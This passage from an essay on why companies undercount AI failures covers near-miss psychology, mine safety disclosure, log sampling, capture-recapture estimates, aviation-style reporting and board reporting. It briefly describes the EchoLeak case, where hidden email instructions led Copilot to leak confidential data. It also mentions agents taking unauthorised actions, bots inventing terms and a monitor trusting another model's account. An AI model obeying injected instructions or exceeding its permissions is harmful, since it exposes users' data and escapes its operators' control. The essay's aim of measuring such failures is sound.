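Managers may also underspend because they misread the incidents they do see. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that people learn little from near misses because they regard them as successes and so feel safer. In one experiment, participants rated a project manager who had narrowly escaped failure about as highly as one who had succeeded. In other experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options.

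A harmless outcome usually deserves much less weight than this. Suppose an AI agent exposes confidential files to the wrong staff, and nobody misuses them. If a manager had thought it equally likely that such exposures lead to misuse 5% or 20% of the time, the harmless outcome should raise his confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54). He has also learned that the agent can expose confidential files, which should probably increase his concern overall.

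Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who thought of a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen tended to take more risks afterwards, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The wording of an incident report could therefore affect spending. A manager might read "agent exposed files, no misuse found" as good news, but ask for tighter permissions after reading "agent exposed files for two hours, and nothing would have stopped someone copying them".

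These experiments tested how individuals judged hypothetical situations. A company's budget also depends on committees, competing requests for money and last year's figures, any of which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

### What companies and investors know about the cost

In July and August 2025, the professional services firm EY surveyed 975 executives who oversaw AI at companies with annual sales above $1 billion. Nearly every company that had introduced AI reported losing some money as a result, often through compliance failures, flawed outputs or bias. EY estimated the combined losses at $4.4 billion (Sterling, *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows*).

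That averages about $4.5 million per company, or less than half a percent of annual sales. The Gordon–Loeb ceiling would be about $1.7 million per company. But a few large losses could account for much of the total, so the average may not describe a typical company. Executives could also report only the losses they knew about. If they knew about a tenth, the true average would be $45 million and the ceiling about $17 million.

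Companies with more developed policies on responsible AI reported better results on sales, cost savings and employee satisfaction. EY advises companies on such policies, so it benefits from that finding. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to write good policies and to make money.

If investors react to AI incidents, they could pressure companies to prevent failures. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, a study by Jiang and colleagues found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risks. Perhaps investors had already taken the risk into account and learned little from the incident. That would reward honest disclosure. But if even vague warnings soften the reaction, a company could protect its share price by adding a sentence to its annual report instead of making its AI safer.

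Pressure from other outsiders has sometimes led to changes. Allmendinger and colleagues give several examples. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car unit, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after a crash in October 2023. Meta stopped using face recognition on Facebook in late 2021, after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement earlier that year. In these cases, regulators, courts or the press already knew what had gone wrong, so the companies did not need an accurate internal count to see that they had a problem. A bot that invents refund terms is unlikely to attract that kind of attention.

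### What happened when mines had to tell investors

The best evidence that publishing incident figures can change a company's behaviour comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their annual and quarterly reports. Owners also had to file a report within four business days whenever inspectors found an imminent danger. Unlike most SEC rules, these had no materiality threshold, so even a large company had to report a problem at one small mine.

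The government already published the same records on a website, so researchers could separate the effect of showing investors the figures from the effect of making them public. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare mines whose owners had to follow the rule with other mines. At the mines under the new rule, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines.

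Injuries could also have appeared to fall if workers had stopped reporting them. To reduce that problem, Christensen and colleagues counted only injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work. Inspectors might also have gone easier on companies that would have to disclose their citations. But if inspectors had downgraded serious violations, minor citations should have held steady or risen, and they fell too.

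The law followed an explosion in April 2010 that killed 29 miners, so public anger might have improved safety even without the law. But a 2006 mine safety law also followed a similar disaster, and the two groups responded alike to that law, which applied to every mine. Public anger alone is therefore less likely to explain why they diverged after 2010.

Coal mines under the new rule also produced 7.1% less coal per hour worked, relative to the others, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that this increased labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. If preventing AI failures also slows down work, companies will have a reason to spend as little on prevention as they can, however good their incident figures are.

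It is less certain that the mines improved because investors reacted. Share prices fell an average of 0.41% relative to the market in the two days after a company reported an imminent danger, and 2.02% after its first such report. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company filed a report as when the danger appeared only on the government website. However, *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found no market reaction to the safety records in coal companies' regular reports, and mixed evidence of a reaction to fatal accidents. Investors may notice an urgent filing about one mine but skim over a table in a long report. Executives may also have acted out of embarrassment, or because they had to sign off on the safety record every quarter.

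The main obstacle to applying this result to AI is the source of the figures. Government inspectors wrote the mines' citations, and anyone who hid a serious injury risked up to five years in prison. An AI company that had to publish its own incident count could lower it by recording fewer incidents, and would look as good as Ashby. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an AI case closer to the mines, in which outsiders produced the figures. An independent audit published differences in how accurately AI systems worked for different groups of people, and the companies that provided the systems then narrowed those gaps.

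### Other reasons for low spending

None of these studies follows an AI company all the way from failures to records, from records to a budget, and from the budget to later failures. In IBM's poll, 40% of organisations where an incident had reached leadership changed a policy or framework, but a new policy doesn't necessarily come with more money. Anthropic moved roughly 150 engineers to security and related work before it found its evaluation incidents, so that decision can't have been a response to them. Each link is plausible, and some have good evidence from other industries, but low spending on AI safety could also have causes unrelated to the incident count.

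Competition can keep a company from spending on safeguards even when its incident records are perfect. If a rival is about to release a similar product, the company may decide that a month spent on safeguards would cost it more in lost customers than the failures would. A well-known problem can go unsolved when staff think they have no time for it, as happened at a BP refinery. Workers there had known for eight years that the refinery was wasting gas by burning it off, and they knew how to stop it. The repair eventually took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

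Managers may also doubt that the available controls work. In the example of Ashby and Barlow, each $100,000 prevents 5% of failures. If it prevented only 1%, it would save either firm $24,000, so neither should spend the money, even with a complete record of failures. Language models have kept inventing things for years, so a manager could reasonably doubt that another filter would help much. She might prefer to wait for a better model from her supplier, especially if she expects one within a few months.

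Gordon and Loeb found that spending little can be rational even when a system is extremely vulnerable. In their second family of curves, a given amount of spending might square the probability that an attack succeeds. If the probability starts at 50%, it falls to 25%. If it starts at 99%, it falls only to about 98%, and if it starts at 1%, there is hardly any risk to remove. A company may therefore get the most for its money by protecting systems of medium vulnerability. If almost any malicious email could trick an AI agent, the company may do better to stop the agent from reading email than to pay for a filter that attackers can nearly always get past.

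In other cases, a company spends little because other people bear the cost, as when scammers steal from a platform's users. More complete records would not change that, but a regulator could use them to make the company pay.

Finally, a company's losses may really be low. Company A in the first example had only 20 incidents and recorded them all. If it spent heavily on prevention because other companies underreport, the money might have done more good elsewhere.

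Some of these explanations lead to different predictions. If Ashby found another 400 of its failures in old support tickets and raised its prevention budget to match, poor records were probably holding spending down. If it instead kept the budget at $100,000, the cause of the low spending would more likely be competition, doubts about the controls or someone else paying for the damage.

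## Estimating unrecorded incidents and designing reports that lose less

Ashby, the invented firm that recorded only 10% of its AI failures, could not have worked out that percentage from its incident log, because the log holds only what staff recorded. But most companies that run chatbots or agents also have usage figures and stored conversations, which they can use to estimate roughly how many failures went unrecorded.

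### Separating use from harm per use

Suppose a bot causes 40 recorded incidents in 100,000 conversations one year and 80 in 300,000 the next. The rate has fallen by a third, from 4 per 10,000 conversations to about 2.7. The bot seems to have become safer to use, though it is doing more harm in total.

The true rate has fallen only if the recorded share held steady. If that share dropped from 30% to 20%, the true number of incidents tripled along with the conversations, and the bot is no safer than before. The company can compare the two years without knowing its recorded share, as long as the share is about the same in both. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about public data, where a stable bias cancels out when analysts compare periods.

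Their method starts by specifying which people or conversations to study, what they are exposed to, and the period over which to count harms. They then estimate harm and exposure separately. They call a trend "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. If the data can't support an answer, they call the trend unclassifiable.

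They applied this to conversations in which US users sought a chatbot's support on suicide and self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while the harmful ones rose from 2.4 million to about 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, so the trend counts as mitigating even though there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations. After allowing for the uncertainty in their estimates, the researchers gave that label a probability of only 59%. They also warn against reading any of the labels without the totals.

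A company has to choose its unit of exposure too. Aviation usually counts departures or flight hours, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). A company could divide an AI agent's failures by the number of tasks or the number of actions. If the agent takes on longer tasks, failures per task may rise while failures per action stay the same. Exposure is harder to measure for misuse, because scammers don't report how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

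### Sampling the logs

A rate based on recorded incidents still leaves out unrecorded ones, and the most direct way to find those is to read a random sample of conversations. If a reviewer reads 3,000 and finds no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1%, each conversation would have a 99.9% chance of containing no failure, so the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For other sample sizes, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of conversations.

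Even with a failure rate below 0.1%, a bot that has a million conversations a month could fail in nearly 1,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If she misses half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. To spot a false answer about a warranty, for instance, she needs the real terms. The company can test her by adding known failures to the sample, or ask a second person to read the same conversations. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a hospital study comparing record reviews with complaints and incident reports, cautions that the results of record reviews depend heavily on how much reviewers agree.

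Random samples often miss rare, serious events. A sample of 3,000 from the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched would have had about a 12% chance of including any of the six runs behind its July incidents. For such events, it is better to have software search everything for warning signs and people check what it flags.

Hospitals use the word "trigger" for a sign that treatment may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal laboratory result or a blood transfusion. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review which concluded that voluntary reporting finds only about 4% of the harms that triggers find. For a support bot, a trigger might be a refund shortly after a conversation, or a customer asking the same question again the next day.

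Triggers miss whatever their designers didn't think of, so a company should also sample what the software did not flag. Suppose a bot has 100,000 conversations in a month. Software flags 2,000, and reviewers confirm 300 failures among them. The reviewers then read 3,000 random conversations from the other 98,000 and find six failures, a rate of 0.2%. That suggests about 196 more failures in the unflagged conversations, for a total of roughly 500. Because the estimate rests on six cases, there could be from about 70 to 430 unflagged failures.

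Directly checking even a few sites can show how much routine records may miss. *Trust but verify* compared routine records with direct reviews of patients in a male circumcision programme in Zimbabwe. The researchers estimated that six clinics could have missed about 3,000 harmful events over three years. Only one clinic's forms agreed with each other during the three months examined, and that clinic had recorded no harmful events.

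### Estimating the total from two sources

A company can also compare two incomplete lists. Suppose staff report 80 incidents in a quarter, a separate search of the logs finds 60, and 12 appear on both lists. The log search found 12 of the 80 that staff had reported, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all incidents, its 60 findings imply a total of 400:

estimated total = staff reports × log findings ÷ incidents on both lists = 80 × 60 ÷ 12 = 400

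The company knows of 128 incidents (80 + 60 − 12), so about 272 are still missing. The staff reports alone cover 20% of the estimated total.

*Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that the method comes from ecology, where researchers tag and release some animals, then count how many in the next catch have tags. With only 12 matches, the estimate is rough. A standard correction for small numbers lowers it to 379, with a 95% interval from about 220 to 540. Even the low end is far above the 128 recorded incidents.

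*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four conditions for the method to work. In a company, both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. Someone must be able to tell when two entries describe the same event. Neither list may depend on the other, and every incident must be equally likely to appear on a given list. When there are few matches, mistakes in matching can change the estimate substantially. If the company overlooked four of the 12 matches, its estimate would rise from 400 to 600.

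The last condition rarely holds, because staff and log reviewers both tend to notice conspicuous cases. The example below uses the same lists as before, but 600 incidents occurred.

| | Conspicuous | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Reported by staff | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Found in the logs | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| On both lists | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Estimate | 100 | 500 | 400 from the totals |

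Nine of the 12 matches are conspicuous cases. They make the log search appear to find a larger share of incidents than it does, so the estimate of 400 from the totals is 200 too low. The company could get the right answer by estimating conspicuous and other incidents separately, but it would first have to sort them correctly, and an estimate based on three matches is very unreliable. It is safer to treat 400 as closer to a minimum. The calculation also leaves out incidents that neither source can capture, such as failures in employees' personal chatbot accounts.

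The log reviewers can reduce the problem by reading conversations chosen at random, since staff reports then don't influence what they read. A third source, such as a company's refund records, can also help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because you can't tell from two lists alone whether they depend on each other.

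Using different kinds of sources can matter more than using many of them. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on actions by AI agents. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that carried the log data, so on average about 7% of actions appeared in no log. The estimates combined two activity logs with a record of what the agents had left behind, such as changed files and sent messages. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical problems, and counting them all as misses lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.

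With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The same outages had removed entries from both logs, so the estimates were on average 54 actions too low, out of roughly 330. In separate simulations, Theodoro found that the method could fail without any sign in its output. A company therefore has to ask in advance what could make its sources miss the same events.

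Outsiders can't estimate unrecorded incidents simply by comparing two public databases. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news coverage, so they tend to pick up the same events. *The Agent Incident Registry* acknowledges a related problem. A single research site supplied the largest block of its records, and companies that disclose more appear in it more often.

### How aviation collects reports

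A company can estimate how many incidents it is missing, but it also needs to lose fewer reports. The best-known system designed for that is in aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to pass the warning on to TWA.

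NASA's *ASRS* describes how this led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but asked NASA to run it, because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences.

A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within 10 days normally avoids a fine or suspension, even if the FAA later finds a violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for details. The analysts then remove anything that could identify the reporter and destroy the original. By the end of 2023, ASRS had received about 2.07 million reports and issued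 7,436 safety alerts.

Those reports can't show how often things go wrong. The FAA says they should not generally be used to determine trends. NASA doesn't verify most of them, some people write mainly to protect themselves, and many events go unreported. Intake grew from about 400 reports a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, probably because the pandemic grounded many flights. A company that copied this system would learn a lot about what its AI gets wrong, but it would still need a random sample to find out how often.

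*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Wei and Heim point out that the aviation model has not transferred well to other industries. NASA also runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part. AI companies compete fiercely and guard technical details, their products cause harm in many industries, and they have almost no unions to help run such a system.

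These obstacles mainly affect an industry-wide system. A single company could adopt most of the aviation rules for its own staff, but its competitors would not hear the warnings, as happened with United's in 1974. NASA also cautions that companies running their own systems may suppress information that makes them look bad.

Collecting reports is also not enough to prevent accidents. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In November 2026, the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* reported an expert committee's finding that the FAA did not consistently use the safety information available to it.

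### Near misses without an overload

A separate category for near misses lets a company record them without inflating its count of harms. Near misses usually make up most of what people have to report. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. The hospital would have lost most of those reports if it had collected only harmful incidents.

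The main objection is that reviewers would have too many reports to handle. Aviation analysts deal with this by screening every report briefly and analysing only some in depth. They keep a broad category for every report, but fewer than 20% go into the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Suppose a company has 1,000 failures a month, and a full analysis takes 30 minutes. Analysing every failure would take 500 hours. Spending two minutes on each and fully analysing one in five would take about 133 hours. A hurried screener will sometimes set aside a report that mattered, so someone should occasionally reread a few of the rejects.

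Clear examples of what to report also reduce the load and make evasion harder. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers exploited unclear rules about handing over documents on safety defects. One carmaker denied that a problem was related to safety and later recalled cars for it.

### Several labels, and events kept beneath the summary

Letting staff put several labels on one event takes little time, but when an event is both a safety and a security problem, the company has to decide who can read the report. Wei and Heim note that people learn from safety problems by sharing them widely, while details of a security weakness can help attackers. A company could let all its engineers read a short account of what happened and restrict the technical details to the security team. Staff should still have to fill in only one form. Under US cybersecurity rules, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have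 at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap.

A company should also keep the original events beneath any summary, so that it can recount them when a definition changes or a first explanation turns out to be wrong. For AI agents, this means keeping more than a description of the damage. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and the companies deploying agents store:

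- everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning
- the exact version and settings of the system, with a log of recent changes
- the tools the agent used, how it got access to them, what it did with them and any errors they returned

Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public accounts don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Its reasoning logs might help settle that, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision. The answer would help engineers choose between teaching the model to distinguish the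 user's instructions from others and training it to refuse malicious ones.

Such logs contain customers' questions, addresses and sometimes medical details, so each extra month of storage increases what a breach could expose. Ezell and his co-authors suggest putting only redacted extracts in the incident report and keeping the full logs for a limited period, which the company would extend if an investigation began. They suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money. The period has to be long enough for someone to notice a problem. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not investigate a failure like Claude's false police tip, which reportedly took Anthropic more than two months to discover.

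Aviation made the opposite choice by destroying original reports to protect the people who wrote them. An AI company can delete the name of the employee who reported a failure and still keep the log of what the AI did.

### Reporting without blame

A company can promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, though it can't grant immunity from the law. To hear about unapproved AI use, it would have to extend the promise to people who used a banned tool. Some employees might treat that as permission to keep using the tool. The company could require them to stop and protect only a person's first report about a given tool, much as the aviation rules withhold protection from recent offenders. The promise should not cover deliberate harm or falsified records.

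Anonymity is less useful inside a company than it sounds. A longer 2025 version of Wei and Heim's paper notes that people fear being identified even in anonymous systems, and that investigators can't ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions. In aviation's system, analysts keep the reporter's name long enough to phone with questions, then remove it.

People also need to see that their reports have an effect. NASA considers feedback much more important than efficient data collection, and it has published a monthly newsletter of lessons from reports since 1979. A support worker who reports that a bot is inventing loan terms, then sees it continue for two more months, probably won't report the next problem.

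### The legal risk of written records

Company lawyers may object that every incident report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Wei and Heim found that people in many industries give fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if courts could not obtain them. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that some companies deliberately keep fewer records because they fear liability.

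Regulators can remove part of this risk. In October 2026, the FAA finalised an order that generally exempts safety information from public records requests if companies share it voluntarily through a government-industry partnership. The order doesn't protect information about possible crimes, falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA may still publish findings with names removed (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

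However, secrecy can protect companies from the people they have harmed. Wei and Heim argue that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems may be necessary. Near misses could go to a confidential system, while the law would still require companies to report serious harm.

Mandatory reporting can also work. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari that found consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average when US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

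Until the law is clearer, a company can ask staff to write down what the AI did and what happened next, and leave judgements about fault to a later investigation. Keeping no records is also legally risky, because a company that doesn't know what its AI has done can't check whether a danger it describes to investors as hypothetical has already happened.

### A reviewer outside the product team

A company's reviewer should have no reason to hide failures, just as NASA has no reason to hide pilots' mistakes. A manager whose bonus depends on a bot's success should not decide which of its failures count. A risk or audit team could draw the random sample, settle disputed labels and prepare the figures for the board.

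Independent reviewers cost money and may know less about the product. Reading 3,000 conversations at a minute each takes 50 hours, and an outsider may not realise that a feature the bot describes doesn't exist. NASA uses experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics as analysts, and a company could similarly borrow engineers from another product for a week each quarter. An AI reviewer would be cheaper, but it might treat another model's account of events as true, as one of Anthropic's monitors did.

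Reports from outside the company are another check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory reports from organisations with voluntary ones and reports from the public. It found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare had caused incidents to be missed and produced data that researchers could not compare.

### When better reporting raises the count

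Most of these changes will raise the number of recorded incidents. A company can avoid mistaking this for a rise in actual incidents by running the old and new methods side by side for a few months. For example, if staff have been reporting about 50 incidents a month and the company adds a log search in April, it can keep counting staff reports separately during those months.

| | March | April | May | June |
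|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports only | 50 | 50 | 48 | 46 |
| Staff reports and log search | – | 130 | 124 | 118 |

A chart that switched from one method to the other would show incidents rising from 50 to 130 in a month. With both rows, directors can see that the jump came from the log search and that both counts then fell. The failure rate in a random sample is a useful third check because it doesn't depend on how willing staff are to report.

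### A one-page report for the board

Failure counts for different AI systems are hard to compare without knowing how much each system is used and how severe its failures are. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives an invented example of a financial firm with two observed failures in its credit assistant and two in its customer chatbot. The paper gives a critical failure three points and a high-severity one two points. The assistant scores five points in 100,000 requests and the chatbot scores four in 500,000, so the assistant's score per request is about six times as high. The weights are a matter of judgement, however, and a board should see the counts as well, because it can't tell from the score alone whether there was one severe failure or several minor ones.

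The sample report below covers the month with 1,000 failures, which the company could have described as 37, 270 or 12 incidents. It lists all three counts so that nobody can pick the most convenient one. The company's bot had 500,000 conversations and its agents carried out 20,000 tasks. An independent reviewer read 3,000 random conversations and 3,000 random agent tasks with no recorded failure, and found no missed failures. By the 0.1% rule, up to about 500 bot failures and 20 agent failures could still be unrecorded, so staff recorded at least 64% of the bot's failures (900 ÷ 1,400) and 83% of the agents' (100 ÷ 120). The company cannot know that staff had in fact recorded every failure.

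#### AI failures this month

| | Hallucinated features | Inappropriate outputs | Unauthorised agent actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed harm | 7 | 10 | 20 | 37 |
| Confirmed or plausible harm | 70 | 100 | 100 | 270 |
| Root causes of those | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Failures per 10,000 conversations or tasks | 14 | 4 | 50 | – |
| Same rate last month | 16 | 4 | 40 | – |
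| Recorded share | At least 64% (whole bot) | At least 64% (whole bot) | At least 83% | – |

- Recorded failures rose from 860 to 1,000. Bot conversations grew by 25%, and the bot's failure rate fell slightly. Agent tasks grew by a third, and the agents' failure rate rose by a quarter.
- Agents caused 20 of the 37 confirmed harms. In 40 of the 100 unauthorised actions, an engineer had given the agent broader permissions than it needed.
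- In the most serious near miss, an agent opened a folder of client contracts to all staff for six hours. Nothing would have stopped someone copying them.
- These figures leave out AI tools that staff use without approval. The reviewer cannot see those conversations.
- The board is asked to approve $60,000 to narrow the agents' permissions by the end of next month. The head of engineering is responsible. If the change works, the agents' failure rate should fall from 50 to about 30 per 10,000 tasks.
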